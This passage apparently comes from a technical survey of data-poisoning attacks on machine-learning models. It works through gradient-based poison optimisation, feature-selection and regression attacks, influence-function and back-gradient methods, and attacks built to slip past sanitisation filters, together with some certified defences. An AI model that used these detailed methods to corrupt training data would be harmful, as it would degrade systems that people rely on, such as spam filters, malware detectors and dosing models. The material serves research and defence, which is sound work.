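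The slope of a least-squares line is a weighted sum of the responses, Σ aᵢyᵢ. Here the weights are

aᵢ = (tᵢ − 1950)/85,850

where tᵢ is the year and 85,850 is the sum of (tᵢ − 1950)² over all the years. The weight aᵢ is the change in slope from one extra day of ice in year i. It is zero for 1950 and largest, in absolute value, for 1900 and 2000. The attacker needs Σ aᵢδᵢ = 0.1.

Suppose first that effort is the sum of squares, Σ δᵢ². The cost of one more day in year i is then proportional to δᵢ, the amount by which the attacker has already changed that year. At the optimum, every year must offer the same increase in slope per unit of cost, because otherwise the attacker could save effort by shifting some of the change to another year. So δᵢ is proportional to aᵢ, and the requirement on the slope fixes the scale:

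δᵢ = 0.1 aᵢ / Σ aⱼ² = 0.1 (tᵢ − 1950)

The attacker removes five days from 1900, adds five to 2000, and changes the years between in proportion to their distance from 1950. This in effect rotates the series around its middle.

Now suppose that effort is the sum of absolute values, Σ |δᵢ|. A day costs the same in any year, however much the attacker has already changed it, so there is no reason to spread the changes. The attacker puts everything where one day moves the slope most. This follows from the inequality

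0.1 = Σ aᵢδᵢ ≤ (largest |aᵢ|) · Σ |δᵢ|

which means that the total change must be at least 0.1 × 85,850/50, or about 172 days. Adding 172 days to the year 2000 achieves this minimum, and in Mei and Zhu's solution only this last point moves. (On paper, removing 172 days from 1900 would do equally well, but only if the lake had been frozen for that long.)

| | squared effort | absolute effort |
|---|---|---|
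| years changed | 100 | 1 |
| largest change | 5 days | 172 days |
| total change | 255 days | 172 days |
| sum of squared changes | 859 | 29,481 |

Both attacks produce a flat line, but they require different defences. Mei and Zhu suggest that human analysts check the items an optimal attacker would be most likely to alter, which in this example are the extreme years. This check would reveal nearly half a year of additional ice in 2000. It would do little against the rotation, which changes no year by more than five days.

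### Wine and spam

Mei and Zhu tested the gradient method on two classifiers. The first was a linear support vector machine that separated good wines from poor ones, using 1,600 wines with 11 measured properties each. The attacker wanted alcohol to seem like the only property that mattered. To obtain target weights, Mei and Zhu relabelled the wines by alcohol content alone and trained a second support vector machine on them.

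The optimised attack reduced the risk to zero with an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved every wine to the nearest position where the target model would incur no hinge loss, also reached zero risk but needed an effort of 515. The optimised attack mostly raised the alcohol values of good wines. Under the definition of effort above, with c = 0.1 as in the experiment, an effort of 370 means that a typical wine moved by about two standard deviations. This attacker changes much of the data set, whereas the 2012 attacker added a few points.

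Mei and Zhu also used a simpler derivative for the support vector machine than Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had in 2012. If training point i incurs hinge loss, it contributes αᵢyᵢxᵢ to w, so they took the derivative of w with respect to xᵢ to be αᵢyᵢ. This treats αᵢ as a constant and leaves out the readjustment of the margin support vectors, which the 2012 derivative included.

The second classifier was a logistic regression spam filter, trained on 4,601 emails with 57 features each. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. The obvious method, setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email, required an effort of 390. The optimised attack reached the same weights with an effort of 232 by lowering the word's frequency in spam and raising it in legitimate mail until it no longer distinguished the two.

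The optimised attack took 28% less effort for the wines and 41% less for the emails. Mei and Zhu did not compare it with the 2012 attack, and they assumed that the attacker knew the learner and its settings.

### Poisoning the choice of features

The two kinds of effort in the lake example correspond to two penalties on a learner's parameters. LASSO, a form of linear regression, penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, so it is a popular way to select a few useful features from many. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights and spreads the weight over many features. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

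Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked all three with the same implicit derivative. For a poison point x_c with label y_c, it comes from a linear system with one equation per feature and one for the offset b:

K · (dw/dx_c ; db/dx_c) = −(1/n) (M ; wᵀ), with M = x_c wᵀ + (f(x_c) − y_c) I

Here n is the number of training points, I is the identity matrix and K contains the average products of pairs of features. Ridge regression adds λ to the diagonal entries of K that correspond to the weights. The second term of M contains the model's prediction error on the poison point, so a point that the model fits badly has more influence.

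LASSO raises a difficulty because its absolute-value penalty has no derivative at zero. Xiao and colleagues showed that the optimality conditions determine a single direction for each zero weight, so an attacker does not have to try many candidates. Their system is still only approximate for LASSO because it lets zero weights change with the data, whereas a small change in the data normally leaves them at zero.

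Xiao and colleagues also went through all the poison points repeatedly, adjusting each in turn, instead of leaving each one fixed once it was optimised. This let them adjust earlier points to account for later ones.

The experiment concerned malware in PDF files. Each of 114 features counted how often a keyword appeared in the file. Xiao and colleagues capped the counts at 20, because an attacker who could add unlimited keywords could influence training at will. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 others, and averaged the results over five random samples. With 75 poison files, or 20% of the enlarged training set, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Adding copies of random training files with the wrong label did much less damage. An attacker who worked from 300 surrogate files did about as well as one who had the victim's own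 data.

The attack disrupted feature selection much sooner than it raised the error. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 highest-weighted features before and after poisoning, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance (about eight of the 30, given 114 features in total). For LASSO, the index fell to almost zero with less than 5% poison, or about 15 files. Ridge regression's top features changed less, probably because its weights are spread over more features.

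This result qualifies LASSO's reputation for robustness. Selecting few features protects a model against random noise, which averages out over many examples. But poisoning pushes the data consistently in one direction, and Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes a model relying on few features easier to manipulate.

### Regression with responses the attacker can choose

In classification, the attacker fixes the label of a poison point and optimises its features, but in regression the response is a number, so the attacker can optimise it too. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, optimised both for attacks on ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net. They describe their work as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, although Mei and Zhu's lake example came earlier.

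Jagielski and colleagues extended Xiao and colleagues' linear system with a column for the response y_c, and showed that the gradient raises y_c if the poisoned model predicts a higher value at x_c than the clean model did, and lowers it if the prediction is lower. The attack therefore continues in the direction it started, so the initial value of y_c matters. They tried two initial values, one that replaces a real response y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with 1 − y, and one that rounds 1 − y to 0 or 1. They also compared two outer objectives, the loss on the clean training data, which Xiao and colleagues had used, and the loss on a separate validation set.

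They tested the attacks on data about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. For each, they took 1,400 records, used a third for training, and averaged over five runs. These are the mean squared errors of LASSO on house prices:

| starting response | attacker optimises | outer objective | error, 12% poison | error, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | features | training loss | 0.034 | 0.054 |
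| 1 − y, rounded | features | training loss | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | features and response | training loss | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 1 − y, rounded | features and response | training loss | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | features and response | validation loss | 0.369 | 0.369 |

The first row shows the older attack, adapted to regression. At 20% poison, the best new attack produced 6.8 times as much error. The poisoned model did worse than one that always predicts 0.5, whose error could be at most 0.25 because every response lies between 0 and 1. Optimising the response made little difference when the attacker measured damage on the training data, and greatly increased the error only when the attacker used the validation loss. The attacks were most effective on the house-price data. For LASSO on the loan data, the best attack produced an error of 0.038 at 20% poison, about 40% more than the older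 attack's 0.027.

With 20% poison in LASSO's training set, the predicted warfarin dose changed by 139% for the median patient and by at least 359% for one patient in ten. With 8% poison, the median change was 75%.

Jagielski and colleagues also built a much faster attack that computes no gradient. It draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and sets the response to whichever extreme gives the larger loss. On the house price data it took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds for the gradient attack on ridge regression and 408 seconds on LASSO. The gradient attack usually did more damage, but the faster attack outperformed it by 11% for LASSO on the loan data and by 40% for ridge regression on the PDF malware data, where the responses are class labels.

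These reversals and the transfer results suggest that the gradient search sometimes stopped at a poor local maximum. For LASSO on house prices, poison computed from a substitute training set raised the victim's error 78% more than poison computed from the victim's own data. For ridge regression on the same data, however, the transferred poison produced only about half the error of the poison computed from the victim's own data.

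TRIM, a defence for regression models, alternates between fitting the model and keeping only the points that fit it best. It kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned level, but the attacks it was tested against were designed without TRIM in mind. Later attacks on regression take such defences into account.

### One altered photograph

A year earlier, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had arrived at the same derivative while trying to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples most responsible for them. They used influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one observation counted slightly more or less.

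Koh and Liang also calculated the effect of changing a training example's features. Let A be the loss on a test input, ℓ the loss on one of n training examples, x that example's features and H the Hessian of the average training loss. Then

dA/dx = −(1/n) (∂A/∂θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x

This is the hypergradient again, and Koh and Liang point out that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the attacks by Biggio and colleagues and by Mei and Zhu.

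They applied it to Inception v3, a large image-recognition network, which they adapted to tell dogs from fish. They trained only its last layer, using 900 pictures of each animal. This amounts to logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers compute, so the inner problem is convex even though the network as a whole is not. The gradient still passes through the whole network, because the attacker changes pixels.

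Koh and Liang attacked each test image separately, altering one or more training images to make the model misclassify it. Each attack used its own altered training set and ran for 100 steps, with retraining after every step. The altered images kept their correct labels, and the changes were too small to affect their pixels when stored in the usual 8-bit format. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the predictions for 335 (57%) of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering two training images was enough for 77% of the test images, and altering ten was enough for all but one. In another trial, they altered a single ambiguous picture containing both a dog and a fish, which flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of one dog.

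The 2012 attack visibly changed its digits and relied on wrong labels, whereas a person checking Koh and Liang's training images would see nothing wrong. The change is easier to detect in the features that the last layer receives. The attack moved an image's pixels by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but it moved the image's features by about as much as that average distance. The attack also works better with a small training set. It pushes the example in a direction in which the other examples hardly vary, so they do little to counteract the change, and Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more data.

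### What the implicit gradient costs

Most of the computation in every attack in this section goes into H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian. For a model with p parameters and n training examples, computing the Hessian takes about np² operations, and inverting it takes about p³ more. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

The attacker can avoid the inverse by doing the calculation in a different order. The outer gradient needs only the product of ∂A/∂θ and H⁻¹, so the attacker solves

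H s = ∂A/∂θ

for the vector s and multiplies s by the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂θ∂D. One solution serves for every example the attacker might change. By contrast, the full matrix dθ*/dD for Mei and Zhu's spam filter would have 57 rows for the word weights and 262,257 columns, one for each number in the training data.

Solving the system requires only the product of H with a given vector t. This Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters move in the direction t. A method Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes it in about the same time as an ordinary gradient, without storing H.

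The conjugate gradient method is a standard way to solve Hs = ∂A/∂θ using products of H with vectors. It finds s by minimising ½ tᵀHt − tᵀ(∂A/∂θ) over t. An exact solution can take p steps, each requiring one pass through the training data, but an attacker can usually stop much earlier.

With large data sets, even a few passes are slow, so Koh and Liang also used a random approximation. It relies on the series

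H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

which converges if the loss is scaled so that H is small enough. With one parameter and H = 0.5, for instance, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. At each step, the method replaces H with the Hessian of a single random training example.

Koh and Liang tested these methods on logistic regression for handwritten digits, with 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters. The direct calculation would take roughly four trillion operations. Conjugate gradients would take nearly as many if it ran for all 7,840 steps, so its advantage comes from stopping early. The random method used 50,000 single-example products and a final pass over the training set, for a total of less than a billion operations. Its estimates of how leaving out one training image would change the loss closely matched the results of retraining.

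Even with faster linear algebra, the attacker has to retrain the model each time the data change, because the implicit formula holds at the optimum for the current data. Xiao and colleagues' algorithm therefore retrains after each adjustment of each poison point. Starting from the previous solution shortens the retraining, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of points.

The formula is correct only if the victim also trains to the optimum. In the one-parameter example from the first section, the formula gives dw/dy = 1/6, but the true value is 0.1 for a learner that takes only one gradient step of size 0.05. Neural network training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, and H may have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downwards in some directions.

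Koh and Liang's remedy was damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, as if the learner had extra regularisation. They tested it on a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, which had 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 training steps. They estimated how removing each of the 100 most influential training images would change the test loss, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured by retraining. This is good enough to rank the images, but the network was tiny by the standards of the time, and Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, later questioned how far such estimates can be trusted in deep networks.

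## Differentiating through the training of neural networks, 2017

Implicit differentiation is poorly suited to neural networks because their training usually stops before it reaches an optimum. Their loss is also non-convex, so even a zero gradient would not determine which of many minima or saddle points the network had reached.

The implicit method is also harder to apply to large networks. The largest network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked in 2017 had more than 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and fill some 800 gigabytes. Conjugate gradients avoid storing this matrix, but the attacker would still have to train the network to high precision before every step of the attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that the method was unusable in practice for deep networks.

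Better approximations have since weakened that conclusion. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* applies the method to modern networks with millions of weights, with only a few times the compute of ordinary training. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) replaces the Hessian with an approximation that takes less compute, and uses it in poisoning attacks, among other applications.

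In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues instead unrolled the training, replacing the optimum θ*(D) with θ_T(D), the parameters after T training steps from a given starting point. These parameters have a definite value even when the loss has many minima.

### From tuning hyperparameters to poisoning data

The method came from research on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the step size or the strength of regularisation. Practitioners usually chose them by trial and error. Bengio (2000), in *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, showed how to compute the gradient of a validation criterion with respect to several hyperparameters at once, using the implicit function theorem in the general case.

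In *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, Domke (2012) worked on images with models that predict by solving an optimisation problem, such as finding the clean picture that best explains a noisy one. Fitting such a model is therefore a bilevel problem. Domke found that the implicit gradient was reliable only if the inner problem was solved accurately enough. On a small test problem with tolerances from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸, anything looser than 10⁻⁴ led to bad search directions. In a larger denoising experiment, the implicit method was slow, and the training loss sometimes rose when Domke made the model more flexible.

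Domke instead defined the prediction as the optimiser's output after a fixed number of steps, and differentiated that output. The number of steps has to be fixed in advance because, if the optimiser stops at a tolerance instead, a tiny change in the model can add or remove a step and make the result jump. With 15 steps, the better optimisers matched the implicit method on a simple denoising task and took much less computation.

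Differentiating through the training steps requires the parameters from every step, in reverse order. Domke used few enough steps to store all of these parameters. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, considered a network whose parameters fill a gigabyte and whose training takes tens of thousands of steps. Storing the parameters from every step would take tens of terabytes, so they proposed recovering them by running the training backwards.

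Their method relies on momentum, a common variant of gradient descent in which the parameters have a velocity v that carries over from one step to the next. With g_t for the gradient at θ_t, each step is

v_{t+1} = γ v_t − (1 − γ) g_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α v_{t+1}

where α is the step size and γ, a number below 1, sets how much of the old velocity remains. Someone who knows θ_{t+1} and v_{t+1} can subtract α v_{t+1} to get θ_t, compute g_t there, and solve the first equation for v_t. In exact arithmetic this recovers the whole path from the final state.

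Maclaurin and colleagues write that this reversal "fails utterly" on a real computer. Solving for v_t means dividing by γ, which magnifies any rounding error. With γ = 0.9, a hundred divisions magnify it about 38,000 times. This happens because optimisation discards information. Many starting points lead to nearly the same end point, so the end point alone cannot identify the start. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored the digits that each multiplication by γ would have lost. For γ = 0.9 this takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, roughly a two-hundredth of the memory for the full path.

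They also pointed out that training data can be treated as hyperparameters. Starting from ten blank images, each labelled with a different digit, they adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on them would do well on 10,000 real images. A poisoning attack can use the same gradient but move the pixels in the opposite direction.

### The back-gradient attack, line by line

Muñoz-González and colleagues turned this technique into an attack. They optimised one poison point x_c at a time, with its label fixed. The forward pass is ordinary gradient descent with step size η, for t = 0 to T − 1:

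θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∂L/∂θ

The poison point influences θ_{t+1} directly, because it contributes to the gradient, and indirectly, because it has already influenced θ_t. The backward pass adds up the direct influences from the last step to the first. It starts with dx = 0 and dθ = ∂A/∂θ, the gradient of the attacker's objective at θ_T, and repeats four lines for t = T down to 1:

1. dx ← dx − η (∂²L/∂x_c∂θ) dθ
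2. dθ ← dθ − η H dθ
3. g ← ∂L/∂θ at θ_t
4. θ_{t−1} ← θ_t + η g

The hypergradient is dx plus any direct effect of x_c on A. At each step, dθ holds the sensitivity of the final damage to the current parameters. Line 1 multiplies this sensitivity by the direct influence of the poison point on that step. Line 2 converts it into the sensitivity one step earlier. Lines 3 and 4 undo the training step, so the attacker does not have to store the training path.

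As in the earlier attacks, the attacker starts from a mislabelled copy of a training point and repeatedly moves it along the hypergradient, but each round needs only T training steps and one backward pass.

Lines 1 and 2 require only products of second-derivative matrices with a vector, so computing one hypergradient takes time proportional to T and memory for a few vectors of the model's size. Storing the path would take memory for T such vectors.

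### Three steps backwards

The one-parameter example from the first section shows what the backward pass computes. The clean points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), the poison point is (1, y) with y = −3, and the validation loss at (1, 1) is (1 − w)². Let the learner start at w = 0 and minimise half the squared error with step size 0.05. (Halving the loss leaves the optimum at w = 1/3 but makes each step half as long.) A training step is then

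w_{t+1} = 0.7 w_t + 0.05 (5 + y)

and after T steps w_T = (1 − 0.7^T)(5 + y)/6. The derivative with respect to y is (1 − 0.7^T)/6, which is 0.05 after one step and 0.162 after ten, against 1/6, or 0.167, at the optimum. An attacker who unrolls ten steps against a victim who trains to the end is wrong by about 3%.

With T = 3, the learner passes through w = 0.1 and 0.17 and stops at 0.219. There dA/dw = −2(1 − 0.219) = −1.562, and the backward pass proceeds as follows:

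| training step undone | dw | added to dy | true earlier w | w recovered by line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| third | −1.562 | −0.078 | 0.170 | 0.185 |
| second | −1.093 | −0.055 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| first | −0.765 | −0.038 | 0.000 | 0.082 |

The contributions sum to −0.171, which equals −1.562 × (1 − 0.7³)/6. Each contribution shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with every later training step, because that step partly erases the poison's earlier effect. As the number of steps grows, 0.05 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) approaches 1/6, the inverse of the Hessian. Near an optimum, unrolling therefore amounts to truncating the series that Koh and Liang used to approximate H⁻¹.

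The last two columns differ because line 4 is approximate. The forward step used the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the attacker does not yet know, so the printed algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters instead. This does not affect the derivative with respect to y, because the second derivatives needed to compute it are the same for every w. The second derivatives for the position x of the poison point do depend on w, and the printed algorithm gives 0.578 instead of the correct 0.551. The error shrinks as the step size decreases.

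The update can be reversed exactly, since w_t = (w_{t+1} − 0.1)/0.7, but each backward step multiplies rounding errors by 1/0.7. After 100 steps, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 0.3, nearly as large as w itself. The factor of 0.7 that makes the derivative converge quickly also makes the path hard to recover. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* calls an update a contraction if it always brings two parameter settings closer together. Grazzi and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the hypergradient always exists for a learner of this kind, a guarantee that neural network training lacks.

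Muñoz-González and colleagues credit both Domke and Maclaurin and colleagues with reversing the training steps, although Domke stored the parameters from each step. The algorithm that Muñoz-González and colleagues printed has neither momentum nor a store for lost digits. Reversal may not have been necessary at their scale, since one copy of 450,000 parameters takes 1.8 megabytes and a few hundred copies would have fitted into less than a gigabyte. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, a 2026 paper co-authored by Muñoz-González, still unrolls training for 30 to 100 steps, but its backward pass reuses the parameters from the forward pass. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, a 2025 paper on much larger models, recovers the parameters by replaying training.

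Storing the path does not help with chaotic training. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps at different learning rates. At high rates, the final loss fluctuated so much that its gradient, though correct at each point, no longer reflected the overall trend. To avoid this, they started with small learning rates and stopped the outer optimisation when the hypergradient began to grow.

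### Spam, ransomware and digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked two linear classifiers, logistic regression and ADALINE (an early method that fits class labels by least squares), and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. They tested the attacks on two data sets. Spambase describes 4,601 emails by the presence or absence of 54 words, and the other data set describes 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs by 400 features of their behaviour. Each run used 100 training examples, 400 validation examples and up to 20 poison points, and the results are averages over ten random splits.

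With 15% poison and perfect knowledge, the attack raised the error on Spambase to as much as 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the neural network. On the ransomware data, the network appeared to be as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. The Spambase network has 54 inputs and ten hidden neurons, which give it fewer than 600 parameters, so its Hessian is easy to invert. The experiment therefore shows that unrolling works on a non-convex learner but does not test the method's advantage on large models.

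The same experiments tested whether poison transferred between models. Poison made for one linear classifier harmed the other almost as much, and harmed the network less but still noticeably. Poison made for the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. An attacker who did not know the victim's model would therefore have done better here with a linear surrogate. This is consistent with later work by Demontis and colleagues, which emphasized the surrogate's complexity.

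Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a logistic regression that classified the ten handwritten digits. They trained it on 1,000 images and unrolled 60 training steps to compute the attack. Adding fewer than 6% poison points almost doubled the overall error and did far more damage than flipping labels at random. They designed a second attack to make the model classify 8s as 3s, by minimising the loss on a validation set that contained only 8s labelled as 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model misclassified them as 3s. The error on 3s rose slightly, and the other digits were hardly affected.

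### The network that barely moved

Koh and Liang had poisoned a deep network by treating its earlier layers as fixed and attacking only the last one. In their last and most ambitious experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through the training of every layer of the convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. They restricted the task to the digits 1, 5 and 6, trained on 1,000 images, and added ten poison points, which they optimised in two passes. They repeated the experiment on five random splits.

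The convolutional network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and poison made for the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random flips did.

Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks may be more resilient, at least when less than 1% of the training data is poisoned, and named the lack of a fuller evaluation as their work's main limitation. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) goes further, describing the 2017 attacks on neural networks as ineffective because accuracy fell by less than 1%. This is fair for the convolutional network, but the ten-neuron network's error on Spambase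 reached 25%.

The 2017 attack on a neural network may have failed because the network resists poisoning or because the attack searched badly, and the experiment could not show which. The poison images give some reason to suspect the search. Those made for logistic regression had visibly changed, while those made for the network looked identical to the originals. Muñoz-González and colleagues thought this might reflect the shape of the network's decision function, since small changes to an input can also make a trained network misclassify it. But evasion attacks and Koh and Liang's attack succeed with invisible changes, whereas the 2017 attack failed. The images are equally consistent with a gradient search that barely changed them.

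Poison tuned to one training run may fail in the next, because a network's final parameters depend on its random starting values and, usually, on the order of the examples. Maclaurin and colleagues drew new random values for each hypergradient so that the learning rates they tuned would not fit only one run. Later targeted attacks unrolled a few training steps over many networks for the same reason.

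Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated the attack on the full MNIST data with all ten digits and 3% poison. The drops in accuracy are in percentage points:

| victim | clean accuracy | drop from label flips | drop from back-gradient attack | hours for back-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 27 |
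| three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 239 |
| convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2,153 |

An attack with three times the share of poison took three months to compute and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Most of that time went into optimising more than a thousand poison points one by one. In another test, with the share of poison fixed at 3%, Lu and colleagues found that the back-gradient attack did less damage as the training set grew. The 2017 results, which used 100 or 1,000 training examples, therefore probably overstate the damage the attack would do to a system trained on more data.

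Lu and colleagues' own attack, which optimises all the poison points together, took 75 hours and lowered the same convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. Part of the network's apparent resistance in 2017 was therefore due to the weakness of the earlier attack. The network was still harder to poison than logistic regression, whose accuracy fell by 2.79 percentage points under Lu and colleagues' attack.

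A neural network is not always harder to poison than a linear model. In the regression experiments of *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, the attack caused larger errors in small networks with two hidden layers than in linear models trained on the same data. The attacker unrolled exactly as many steps as the victim trained for, with the same step size, and controlled up to 45% of the data. These networks had at most a few thousand parameters, so the results are weak evidence about deep image classifiers.

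## Poisoning a learner that defends itself, 2017 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far assume a victim who trains on all the data they receive. A victim who expects poison can discard suspicious points before training, or choose a training method that limits the influence of any one point. Discarding points shrinks the feasible set Φ, because the attacker gains nothing from a point the victim discards. Changing the training method changes the inner problem. In both cases, an attacker who knows the defence can include it in the nested problem and optimise against it.

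### A limit on the damage from any attack

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage the best possible attack could do to a learner that filters its data. One of their filters removes points that lie too far from the centre of their class. Another does the same but measures distance only along the line through the two class centres. In the simplest version, the victim knows the true centres, so the filter is fixed and the poison cannot shift it.

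Let F be the set of points that pass the filter, and suppose the attacker adds k points from F. The attacker wants a high loss on test data, and with enough data this is close to the loss on the clean training data. Since losses are never negative, adding the poison's own loss can only increase the total:

L(clean, θ*) ≤ L(clean + poison, θ*)

The learner minimises the right-hand side. If the attacker tries to maximise the same quantity, the two levels of the problem become a contest over one number. The damage is then at most

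max over poison in F of [ min over θ of L(clean + poison, θ) ]

Here the learner responds to the attacker's choice. Reversing the order, so that the attacker responds to the learner, can only help the attacker, which gives a larger bound:

min over θ of [ L(clean, θ) + k · (largest loss of any point in F at θ) ]

For a convex loss, this is a single-level convex problem, and any θ gives a valid upper bound. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly finds the point in F with the largest loss under the current parameters, adds it to the poison and takes a gradient step. This produces both an upper bound and a candidate attack, made up of the collected points, to compare with it.

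In the one-parameter example from the first section, suppose the filter accepts only points (1, y) with y between −3 and 3. The clean loss is 5(1 − w)², and the largest loss of an accepted point is (|w| + 3)². Their sum is smallest at w = 1/3, where it equals 13.3, and the worst accepted point there is (1, −3), which is also the attacker's best choice. But the clean loss after this attack is only 2.2. The other 11.1 is the loss on the poison point, which the attacker does not care about. The bound is this loose because one point in three is poison and the filter accepts points that fit very badly.

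The argument assumes that the data set is large enough for training loss and test loss to be close, and that genuine outliers have little effect on the model. The second assumption is needed because the bound keeps every clean point in training, while a real filter discards some. The result is therefore an approximate limit on the test loss.

Steinhardt and colleagues found that, with a fixed filter, two data sets resisted attack: handwritten 1s and 7s, and the dog and fish images from Koh and Liang's experiments. But adding 3% poison to a third data set, IMDB film reviews that a classifier has to label as positive or negative, raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

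The victim usually has to estimate the class centres from data that already contain the poison. The attacker can then shift the centres, which also moves the accepted region. Against a filter of this kind, 30% poison raised the error on the handwritten 1s and 7s to 40%, although a fixed filter had protected the same data.

### Filters as constraints

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked a wider range of filters. Besides points far from a centre, these filters flagged points that were far from their nearest neighbours, had a high training loss, or did not fit the main directions of variation in the data. The attacker solves the usual nested problem with the added constraint that every poison point must pass the filter. Because the filter learns from the poisoned data, changing the poison points also changes the constraint.

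The attacker can exploit this by placing poison points close together. A single mislabelled point is far from its neighbours, but each of fifty near-identical points has 49 close neighbours.

Concentrating the poison need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear learners, if some set of poison points produces a given model, then copies of just two distinct points, one per class, produce the same model. Logistic regression shows why. Let a be the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label of a training point x. The point pulls the parameters towards its own label with a force of a·x. Several poison points of one class pull with a total force of

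Σ aᵢxᵢ = (Σ aᵢ) · x̄, where x̄ is the average of the points weighted by aᵢ

Enough copies of the single point x̄ have the same effect on the model as the original points. If the filter's accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then x̄ passes the filter whenever the original points do. The number of copies never exceeds the original number of points, because 1/a is a convex function of the model's score. But that number may be a fraction, so, as Costa and colleagues point out, the theorem does not directly apply to an attacker who must add a fixed whole number of points with fixed labels.

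Even with only two points to place, the attacker still has to account for retraining. Koh and colleagues approximated this in three ways.

The influence attack follows the implicit hypergradient from the earlier sections. After every step, it must move each point back into the accepted region and retrain the model.

The KKT attack reverses the order of the work. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters, a model that does badly on test data but fits the clean training data tolerably well. Training will arrive at the decoy if the gradient of the training loss is zero there, so the attacker looks for accepted points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data:

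minimise ‖ ∂L(clean, θ_decoy)/∂θ + ∂L(poison, θ_decoy)/∂θ ‖²

Because θ_decoy does not change during this search, the attacker does not need to retrain the model until the end. The attack's success depends on the choice of decoy, and the available budget may be too small to reach some decoys.

The min-max attack reuses the 2017 argument but replaces the test loss with the total training loss. It repeatedly adds the point with the largest loss among those the defense accepts. Without a further constraint, it picks exactly the points that a loss-based filter removes. Koh and colleagues therefore also required each point to have a low loss under a decoy model, which roughly matches the model the filter will use if the attack succeeds.

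With 3% poison, these attacks raised the error on the Enron spam data from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%. The filters defeated older attacks that did not take them into account, so testing a filter only against those older attacks would badly overstate its protection.

As with the 2012 attack, some of this damage comes from the loss function. If a learner could directly minimise its number of mistakes, poison equal to 3% of the clean data could raise its error on the clean data by at most 3 percentage points over the best clean model, because that model would make at most one extra mistake per poisoned point. For the spam filter, this would mean a training error of around 6%. The hinge and logistic losses give no such guarantee, but learners use them because directly minimising mistakes is computationally intractable in general.

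### Regularisation that the victim retunes

Xiao and colleagues' attack on feature selection had succeeded against regularised learners, even though regularisation should limit how far a few points can move the model. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) attributed part of that success to an experimental set-up that kept the strength of regularisation constant. A victim who tunes it on validation data would choose a different value once the data was poisoned.

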